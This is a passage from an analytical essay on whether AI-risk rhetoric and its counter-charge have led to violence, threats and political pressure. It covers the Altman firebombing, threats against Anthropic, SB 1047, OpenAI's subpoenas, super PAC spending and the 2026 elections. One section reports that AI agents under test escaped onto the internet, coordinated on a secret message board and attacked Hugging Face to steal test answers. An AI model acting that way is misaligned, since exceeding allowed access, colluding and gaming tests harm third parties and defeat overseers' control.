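| Abortion | Yes, doctors | Courts and legislatures | Most condemned it | Mostly moral | 11 |

Killings occurred only where campaigners blamed someone an attacker could reach, but naming such a person did not always lead to a killing. Kramer gave a large and desperate readership Fauci's name, employer and supposed crime, yet nobody is known to have attacked Fauci over AIDS.

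Whether leaders condemn violence is an even less reliable guide to whether it happens. The main anti-abortion organisations condemned violence, but it still happened. Kramer said he wanted a terrorist army and never got one. The condemnations may have prevented some murders of doctors, but they can't have much effect on someone like Hill, who had already decided that the leaders lacked the courage of their beliefs.

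Personal grievances don't predict the violence well either. AIDS activists were burying their friends and expected to die themselves. Most of the men who killed abortion providers had suffered no comparable loss, and Thompson's company had never insured the man accused of killing him.

The chance to negotiate fits the outcomes better. Fauci could offer ACT UP part of what it wanted, and a dying man who got a drug through the parallel track was better off even if the rest of the system stayed slow. Someone who thinks every abortion is a murder has much less reason to welcome a compromise that halves the number. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay can appeal, but patients appeal fewer than 1% of refusals on the federal insurance marketplace, and winning an appeal changes nothing for other patients. Still, bombings of abortion clinics were common in the mid-1980s, when opponents of abortion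 had an ally in the White House, so access to power didn't prevent that violence.

Whether campaigners turn to violence may depend just as much on what they need from the accused. Roeder thought killing Tiller would stop the abortions Tiller performed. AIDS activists needed Fauci to act, and killing him would not have started a drug trial. Thompson's murder fits this pattern less well, since UnitedHealthcare appointed another chief executive. An attacker might still have hoped to frighten the industry or draw attention to it.

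Andreessen's charge, like Kramer's, is about delay, but Kramer needed the people he accused to run trials and approve drugs, while accelerationists only need safety advocates to get out of the way. In other respects, Andreessen's charge is closer to the drug-lag campaign, which also named few culprits, had political allies and spoke for people who mostly didn't know they were victims.

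## Threats and violence on each side

By December 2026, prosecutors had charged one man with trying to kill the head of an AI company, while nobody seems to have physically attacked a safety advocate over AI. Most threats have also been against AI companies, though many of the people who made them had motives unrelated to human extinction.

In the table below, a link to rhetoric is "shown" if the person's own words repeat its ideas, "alleged" if only other people report a connection, and "absent" if the public evidence reveals no connection or suggests another motive. Even a shown link doesn't prove that the rhetoric caused the act.

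| Date | Target | Event | Legal status | Link to rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI staff | Reported threat by a co-founder of Stop AI | No known charge | Doom rhetoric: alleged |
| April 2026 | Indianapolis councilman who backed a data centre | Shots into his home | No suspect made public that month | Absent |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman and OpenAI | Firebomb at home, threats at headquarters | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea | Doom rhetoric: shown |
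| 12 April 2026 | Unclear | Gunfire near Altman's home | Two arrests for negligent discharge | Absent |
| April to August 2026 | Anthropic staff and offices | Several threats | Reports to police; no known charge | Absent in the cases described below |
| By April 2026 | Gary Marcus, an AI critic | An investor's reported call for violence | No known charge | Counter-charge: absent |
| Undated | Opponents of AI | Threats by some accelerationists | No known charge | Counter-charge: alleged |
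| Year to April 2026 | Local officials | At least six cases of threats or harassment | Not stated | Unknown, as is the side responsible |

### Sam Kirchner

In the first case, Stop AI announced in November 2025 that Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted a colleague who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. His colleagues feared he might get a weapon and use it on people who work at AI companies, so they expelled him and told the police. On 21 November they found his home in Oakland unlocked and empty. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day, after callers told police that he had threatened to go there and murder people. No attack followed, and weeks later he was still missing.

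Kirchner helped found Stop AI, whose members risked prison to stop superintelligence, so his fear of extinction probably contributed to the threat. But the public knows about the threat only through other people's accounts, and the quarrel began over money. If the reports are right, his case weakens the evidence from Stop AI's blockades that sincere believers can stay peaceful, since at least one of them no longer wanted to. It also shows that the group was willing to report a co-founder.

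### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. About an hour and a half later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. This account comes from FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), which supports the federal charges. It is the prosecution's version, and such statements are meant only to show that there is enough evidence for an arrest.

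The document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the writer states that he has "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and lists the names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survives, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

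This is the strongest evidence in either record that someone acted on a belief about AI. Moreno-Gama expected extinction and held particular people morally responsible for it. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". Critics who taunt peaceful safety advocates also assume that people prove their belief in the danger through violence. Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama read such taunts, but he seems to have accepted their argument, which most safety advocates reject.

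Moreno-Gama may have taken ideas from elsewhere too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, links to an earlier Journal report that he had called in online messages for "Luigi-ing" tech chief executives. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. If the report is right, Moreno-Gama may have attacked Altman because of doom rhetoric while also following the example of a killing over health insurance.

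Mowshowitz describes Moreno-Gama's connection to the campaign group PauseAI as slight. Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on its public Discord server, an online chat forum, and none explicitly called for violence. He held no formal role and took part in no formal campaigns. Garry Tan attributes the attack to the wider movement's language. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Moreno-Gama may have read much that his 34 messages don't reflect. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows whether the group's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama or whether he came to the server because he was already afraid.

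PauseAI condemned the attack and argued that a thriving movement for a pause helps prevent such extreme situations. The argument has some merit, since people with a lawful way to act on their fears may be less likely to despair. But so soon after a firebombing, it can sound like a warning of what will happen if the movement fails, and Mowshowitz thought that making it risked raising tensions for little gain.

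### The case against Moreno-Gama

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the possible sentences run from 19 years to life. The federal charges are attempted damage to property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

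His public defender, Diamond Ward, said in April that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been in "an acute mental health crisis". She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents also said he had been ill and they had been trying to get him treatment. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder.

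Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty. At a July hearing, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge sends a defendant to treatment instead of trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking this for the time being. She now said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date for his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

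Prosecutors have reason to emphasise his beliefs and the defence has reason to emphasise his illness, but both explanations could be true. Psychosis can lead a person to commit violence over ideas that other people hold without becoming violent. If that happened here, safety advocates could not have predicted the attack from how most of their audience behaves, but their message might still reach another unwell person.

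### Gunfire in San Francisco and Indianapolis

Two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported what it thought was a second attack on Altman's home. Police had arrested two people, aged 25 and 23, for negligent discharge of a gun. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

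The mistaken version had already spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes an interview from that same Monday with Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Covarrubias condemned "the attacks" on Altman's home, in the plural. There was probably only one attack on Altman, although early news reports can lead readers to count two.

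The shooting in Indianapolis was more clearly hostile. Someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, shortly after he backed a proposed data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The police named no suspect or motive at the time, and the FBI was helping them.

If the person who fired the shots left the note, the motive was presumably opposition to the data centre. But the Inquirer reports that residents across the country oppose these buildings because of higher power bills, noise and other disruption. Someone can oppose a data centre without expecting AI to kill anyone, so the note is poor evidence that doom rhetoric influenced the shooter.

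### Threats against Anthropic

On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby behind an employee with a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) treats it as intimidation, but it may have been a sincere warning, perhaps from someone confused. The man's words, which Ellis and colleagues report from official records, fit either reading.

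That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children. He called this "punishment" for a theft he blamed on the company, so his stated grievance was not about extinction.

Anthropic reported threats to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays the San Francisco Standard's review of police records. In five of these cases, people had made the threats in conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, or with customer support. The motives in three of the cases are fairly clear:

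- In June a man in Oklahoma wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. He was angry about a refund after spending more than $1,000 on credits to build an app.
- In July someone wrote that they would take 20 pounds of explosives to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Asked about it in November, the person complained of the harm AI does to "people with neurodivergent profiles".
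- In August a man wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". He later said he had been joking and was embarrassed.

None of the three mentioned extinction in the reported words. Anthropic's security staff found the Oklahoma threat credible because the man had a criminal history involving violence, although the company has no office in that state. An analyst did not think the bomb threat was credible, and the offices were closed that week anyway. Employees had good reason to be frightened by some of these messages, but it would be a mistake to count all nine as attacks inspired by "doomers".

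Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate clients, found that threats against AI executives and data centres increased sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Il Post repeats this figure without giving the number of threats. A rise from 10 to 70 would be much less alarming than one from 1,000 to 7,000. The period also includes the firebombing, which must have set off a lot of angry talk online. Liferaft also sells protection against such threats.

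Even if the rise was real, doom rhetoric may explain only part of it. Il Post attributes the hostility mainly to fears about jobs, the environment and social stability. It also blames AI executives for long predicting that their products would replace workers and even have apocalyptic effects. Spending on bodyguards was already growing before the attack on Altman's home. Almost 40% of leading technology companies reported paying for executives' security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier.

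### Threats against safety advocates and critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often accused AI companies of overselling their products, wrote on social media that an investor had "called for violence against me" that day and that another had lied about him. After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz quoted the post as evidence that the problem exists on both sides.

Marcus didn't name the investor or repeat the investor's words, so readers cannot tell whether this was a threat, a crude joke or something in between. He also didn't say that the investor had accused him of delaying cures. He added, "They are feeling the heat," which suggests he thought the motive was anxiety about the industry's prospects. An investor might well be angry with a critic who says AI companies are overvalued, whatever the investor believes about patients.

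The only direct link between the counter-charge and threats of violence is Mowshowitz's remark that some accelerationists have threatened people for delaying cures. The claim is plausible, and he follows the debate very closely. But he gives no names, dates or quotations to support it, although he quotes about a dozen people by name elsewhere in the same post.

Those quotations are taunts daring safety advocates to prove their sincerity through violence. They aren't threats against the advocates, and if somebody took the dare, the victim would be on the accelerationists' side. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who called the tactic "essentially a false flag by proxy of stupidity". Such taunts might make an attack on an AI company more likely, although the people making them don't want one.

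There is even less evidence about threats against regulators. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University research group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the year before the attack on Altman's home. The Inquirer's report of the count doesn't separate officials who supported AI projects from those who resisted them. Residents have often been furious about data centres, so officials who approved them may have received most of the threats.

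Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote some of the best-known AI safety bills, has received death threats. The well-known ones were about subjects other than AI, including his support for LGBTQ rights.

### Garry Tan and the San Francisco supervisors

The clearest case of a technology investor's words turning up in threats arose from a quarrel about San Francisco politics, not AI. In January 2024, long before he accused safety advocates of inspiring the attack on Altman's home, Garry Tan posted a message that named seven members of the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, and told them to "die slow". The words came from a song by the rapper Tupac Shakur. Tan deleted the post and apologised.

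Within days, several supervisors received letters at their homes saying that Tan was right and wishing them and their families a slow and painful death. Some recipients went to the police, but no attack is known to have followed.

This link meets the table's definition of "shown", and it is the closest in the record because the letters repeated Tan's wish and named him. Tan presumably didn't want anyone to send them, and most people who saw his post must have taken it as a drunken-sounding insult or a song lyric. Still, the letters show that a wealthy investor's hostile language can reach someone willing to frighten officials at home. Mowshowitz argues that anyone whose rhetoric violent people echo should examine it closely, and this applies to Tan as much as to PauseAI.

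The case gives only limited support to fears about the counter-charge, because Tan wished death on seven people by name, while Andreessen proposed persuasion and named nobody. Andreessen's sentence would be more likely to have the same effect as Tan's if somebody attached it to a list of names.

### What the imbalance can show

AI executives are currently in more danger than safety advocates. An executive deciding whether to hire a guard has no reason to care whether a threat comes from fear of extinction, anger about a refund or a delusion. Every incident on the list is therefore relevant to that decision, and far more of them involve executives than safety advocates.

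The list is much less useful for judging which rhetoric is worse. Only the firebombing has a demonstrated link to doom rhetoric, and Kirchner's reported threat has an alleged one. If doom rhetoric inspired ten times as many attacks as the counter-charge, the chance that a single attack would hit an AI company would be about 91%. If each inspired the same number, it would be 50%. One attack on a company is therefore about 1.8 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which is weak evidence that doom rhetoric inspires more attacks. Counting Kirchner's threat as a second attack would raise the ratio to about 3.3.

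The camps also differ in size. If fifty times as many people feared extinction from AI as thought delay was murder, and people in both groups were equally likely to become violent, the first attack would almost certainly be on an AI company. Even if those who thought delay was murder were ten times as likely to become violent, there would still be five attacks on companies for every one on safety advocates. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the record of attacks can't show how likely either belief is to lead the average person who holds it to violence.

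The companies are also far better at recording threats. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks people of concern to catch "escalation patterns early", and The American Prospect reports that the company now routinely notifies police departments around the country. Its security staff were already tracking several of the people whose conduct it reported. Common Dreams, drawing on the Prospect's reporting, describes an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist that lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime as threats to investigate.

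A blogger or a small campaign group has no such staff. When someone threatens Marcus, the only public trace may be his own post. Anthropic files a report even if it doubts that the threat is real, and journalists can later find the report in police records. The companies' list is therefore longer partly because it includes a joke about a rifle, while similar messages to safety advocates may never have been made public. But this doesn't mean that dozens of attacks on advocates went unreported, since a firebomb at a campaigner's house would have made the news.

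Opponents of safety advocates could fairly object that the table leaves out the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the San Francisco Bay Area community that worries about AI. Authorities have linked its members to several killings between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. None of the victims is known to have worked on AI, and the landlord had been in a dispute with members over unpaid rent. The killings may help explain how a tiny group can become violent, but they aren't evidence that people attack AI companies because they fear extinction.

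The two beliefs also give a violent person very different targets. Altman is famous, and the San Francisco Standard printed his address and a photograph of his house in its article about the supposed second attack. Few people could name a legislator who has slowed AI. No law had imposed a long halt on AI development, so an accelerationist in 2026 had little delay to be angry about. The lack of attacks on safety advocates may mean the counter-charge is harmless, or only that nobody has yet had much reason to act on it.

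Safety groups could make the comparison fairer by keeping their own records of threats, noting the date, exact wording and any motive the sender gave. If Mowshowitz is right that some accelerationists threaten people for delaying cures, even a few such messages would be better evidence than anything now public. Companies could help by separating threats over extinction from those over jobs, data centres or a customer's bill.

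## Pressure on safety advocates through law, money and office

If Andreessen's charge makes hostility toward safety advocates seem justified, that hostility is most likely to appear in attack advertisements, legal demands for documents and statements by officials, because investors and officials who accept the charge do not need to use violence.

One way to check whether the accusation has served as a public excuse for putting pressure on safety advocates is to look at the reasons people gave at the time. These may differ from their real reasons, since a donor may believe one thing and tell voters another, but an accusation has to be made in public to serve as a public excuse.

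### SB 1047 and the claim about jail

Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to get yearly outside audits, and to have a way to shut their models down. Mission Local reports that eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the dangers "hypothetical", and that some technology magnates called them "science fiction".

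Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Garry Tan runs, warned that the bill might send developers to jail just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. The claim had some basis, because early versions required developers to certify certain safety documents under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Wiener called the claim false, and in August 2024 legislators replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, after which the claim had no basis.

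The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the supporters' account, based on anonymous sources who worked to pass the bill. It describes the campaign by Andreessen's firm as confrontational and dishonest, but suggests that other opponents may have had more political influence. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favour it after changes. Opponents publicised a poll with heavily loaded wording. When the two sides agreed on fairer wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

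The bill passed both houses easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, possibly while curtailing "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Those words come closest to an argument about lives, but they fall far short of a charge of murder. Other opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify). Few of them relied on death counts, since it is hard to estimate how many patients would die because a company like OpenAI was audited once a year.

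### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On the evening of 19 August, a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. Another was Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was campaigning for Wiener's milder replacement, SB 53.

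OpenAI's stated reason for the subpoenas concerned Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure, not patients. Encode had taken Musk's side in court. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode and that companies routinely use a sheriff to deliver such papers.

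A company in a lawsuit with a billionaire can reasonably ask whether he is paying the groups that support him. But OpenAI went much further, demanding all of Johnston's communications with journalists and lawmakers about the company and asking Encode for documents about SB 53, a bill with no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to "intimidate critics into silence" and said this was the most stressful period of his career. Encode had three full-time employees. A large company can send such a demand easily, but answering it can take up much of a small group's time.

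OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, criticised the subpoenas publicly. They also failed to stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that autumn.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for accelerationists because it reduces AI safety to one company's commercial tactic. By November Sacks was talking about a "doomer industrial complex", according to Roytburg (2025).

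The suspicion has some basis, because expensive rules hurt small companies more than large ones. But it doesn't explain the fight over SB 1047 well, since the bill applied only to the largest developers and three of the richest opposed it.

It was Amodei who brought up medicine, saying in his reply that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should encourage uses such as medical breakthroughs and disease prevention while limiting harmful ones. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a prominent investor, defended the company. Hoffman had been an influential opponent of SB 1047, so people who oppose a safety law aren't always hostile to those who want one.

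### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

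This is the only case in which Andreessen, who made the charge of murder, paid for a campaign against a particular safety advocate. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' laws. "Abundance" may include cures, but the network does not accuse anyone of killing patients. The advertisements against Bores were even less related to that charge. They attacked his former job at the data company Palantir, although NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the network's donors.

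Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary.

The defeat of Bores, a safety advocate, is hard to attribute to accelerationist money, because nearly twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor and also had $10 million in help from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. He too campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationist network's spending didn't help elect an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cast doubt on whether the result would scare future candidates away from the subject.

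The larger aim may have been to frighten other politicians. Bores warned that the advertisements would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, according to Newsday. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. A group builds up a huge fund, spends part of it punishing a few opponents, and rewards friendly candidates in both parties. If the threat works, most politicians drop the issue and never become targets. Success is therefore hard to measure, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

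### After the attack on Altman's home

Sriram Krishnan's post in April 2026, two days after the firebombing, was the clearest attempt by an official to blame safety advocates for violence. He wrote that "doomers" must look seriously at what they had "helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer). In The Verge's fuller version, he also told them not to rely on having condemned the attack. He misquoted the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "If we build it everyone dies", which turns a warning about any developer into a warning about "we", presumably the industry.

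The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without saying which side she meant. People replying to Krishnan pointed out that AI executives had also predicted disaster.

Mowshowitz read Krishnan's post as a demand that people stop discussing a consequence they believe is probable, and thought this was especially bad coming from a senior official. His worry is fair, though Krishnan threatened no penalty. Others were more direct. Shoshana Weissmann, a policy commentator, wrote that promoting the idea of AI ending humanity contributed to the violence and "has to stop". The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now does more harm than good, because experts are already discussing the risks (The AI Daily Brief). Critch also fears catastrophe, so his advice is hard to dismiss as an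 accelerationist's attempt at censorship.

Andreessen's remark about preachers of an apocalypse cult went furthest, because it held them legally as well as morally responsible. Mowshowitz counted this as a call to jail political opponents for free speech. He may have read too much into it, since "legal responsibility" could also mean lawsuits for damages. Either kind of case would probably fail in an American court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government can't punish speech for encouraging violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book predicting extinction falls far short of that standard. The members of Stop AI who went on trial were charged with blocking doors, not for anything they had said about OpenAI.

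These people blamed safety advocates for violence. None of them argued that advocates should be quiet because delay kills patients. Tan came closest to that argument on Garry's List, where he answered the accusation of mass murder by saying that developers are "transforming medicine, science, and human potential". But he was defending developers, and didn't call their critics killers.

### What the reasons have in common

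| Pressure | Main reasons given | Deaths from delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against SB 1047 | Speculative risks; harm to start-ups and open-source AI | No |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Suspected ties to Musk and competitors | No |
| Sacks's accusations | Self-interest; fear-mongering; harm to start-ups | No |
| Spending against Bores | Abundance; competition with China; one national law | Not explicitly |
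| Krishnan's post | Incitement to violence | No |
| Calls to silence or sue advocates | Incitement to violence | No |

The argument that slowing AI kills people does not appear in any row, except perhaps as part of "abundance". The only report of accelerationists using it to justify hostility is still Mowshowitz's remark about threats, which includes no names.

Perhaps the advertisements leave out the charge because it is bad politics. Calling a popular state senator a murderer is unlikely to win over voters who dislike AI companies, while jobs and China are familiar subjects. An investor could still believe the charge and feel more righteous about paying for the advertisements, and nobody can rule that out for Andreessen. But he also stood to lose money from regulation, which would explain his donation without any concern for patients. Self-interest would also explain OpenAI's actions, since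 it had a lawsuit to win and a bill it wanted changed.

Opponents who called the dangers "science fiction" were defending a premise of the counter-charge, that the risk is too small to justify delay, even if few of them accused anyone of causing deaths.

### Hostility and ordinary politics

Lobbying, subpoenas and election spending are legal, and safety advocates use all three. Investigators working for Stop AI's defence served Altman with a subpoena on stage. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), though on condition that the money not go to elections.

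The side that wants more regulation spent more. By June 2026 its super PACs had put nearly $28 million into the elections, against $22 million from groups like Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026). Gage puts the totals by 6 November at $44.4 million and $27.9 million. The larger figure includes populist groups that oppose data centres as well as the safety groups. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 opposing candidates, all of whom lost.

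Anyone who thinks Public First was entitled to spend $15 million to elect Bores has to accept that Leading the Future was entitled to spend $8.1 million to defeat him. The advertisements may have been misleading, but so are many political advertisements. But if the sides were reversed and Anthropic used a lawsuit to demand an accelerationist blogger's messages to legislators about an unrelated bill, safety advocates would rightly be outraged. OpenAI's subpoenas therefore look worse than the spending against Bores, even though they cost much less and a court procedure allowed them.

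Officials should meet a stricter standard than donors. Sacks and Krishnan were entitled to argue with safety advocates, and a White House adviser who thinks a company is exaggerating a danger should say so. But a nonprofit or a company can't treat a hostile post from the White House as just another opinion, because the government can investigate it, deny it contracts or write rules against it.

### After the break-ins

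Two years after the letter called the dangers "hypothetical", agents that OpenAI was testing got unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own.

Wiener told Mission Local, "We were called 'doomers' and 'decels,'" and said that "we were right, and the critics were wrong." He was right at least that agents could escape their makers' control, which the critics had called science fiction. The attack did not settle whether AI might kill everyone, and it is not evidence about whether SB 1047 would have burdened start-ups.

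It is uncertain whether SB 1047 would have helped. Wiener believes it would have covered the incident, and Calvin thinks its mandatory audits could have prevented failures of this kind. SB 53 had dropped the audits, and a state official testified that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet its reporting threshold. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047 but now wanted SB 53 strengthened.

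Support for the idea continued despite the pressure. In 2026, Illinois passed the country's first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The law's author joined Wiener and Bores in their September call for a pacing agreement. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

The accusation of self-interest continued after the break-ins too. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how quickly critics turned on Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic. Musk called Coxon's warning part of a "psy op", a campaign of psychological manipulation. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that some funders of AI safety groups were also Anthropic investors. That is a conflict of interest, but it is odd evidence against Coxon, who had just left the company and accused it of gambling with people's lives.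 The suspicion fits Wiener better, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given his congressional campaign hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The November elections

Leading the Future lost its biggest bet in a competitive general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sledge had already found that the two AI networks were avoiding such contests and putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together won the races they were always going to win, but that most of the money they spent on competitive races went to supporting losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics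 was clearly not working.

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans explains much of this. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) attributes much of the outcome to anger over data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though those votes need not reflect fear of extinction.

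In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cautioned that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, since more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and accelerationists still had allies in the White House. But several politicians had just won by promising to regulate AI, which made it harder to threaten others with defeat for doing so.

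## Stating the cost of delay without accusing anyone

People who think slowing AI will cause deaths can say so without calling anyone a murderer. wolajacy named no culprit in the slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Thayer (2026) responded to the same concern by proposing that AI shift from improving itself to curing cancer. Safety advocates can argue with either of them about medicine or risk, but if accused of murder, they are more likely to argue about the accusation.

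### Mowshowitz's rules

After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz listed things he wanted people worried about AI to stop saying, even if they believed them:

- that their opponents are "murderers" or "evil", and above all "mass murderers" or "child murderers"
- "what did you expect", in response to violence
- that AI companies "brought this on themselves"
- that violence is the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies

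He makes an exception for people who are legally murderers. He also asks his allies to stop accusing opponents of arguing in bad faith to please AI companies, and he avoids the word "traitor". He thinks such language makes violence more likely and convinces neither its targets nor onlookers.

The statements he accepts are nearly as alarming. People may say that one thing will lead to another if they are very confident of it, or give their own probability if they aren't. They may also call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, and call the most advanced AI models weapons of mass destruction. That last label is hard to reconcile with his aims, because governments have gone to war over weapons of mass destruction, and the phrase inflames people without describing what the model can do.

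Mowshowitz also breaks his own rule that people should have strong evidence before accusing an opponent of insincerity. He says anyone who objects to the phrases he considers acceptable should be presumed to be in bad faith, unless they think the whole danger is obvious nonsense.

By these rules, Stop AI should drop "attempted murder" and Andreessen should drop "a form of murder", though he could still predict deaths from a long slowdown. After an attack on a safety advocate, an accelerationist also shouldn't say that people who block cures should have expected it. Katja Grace could still say that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. A cancer patient might find that infuriating, but Grace would be making a claim about consequences without accusing anyone.

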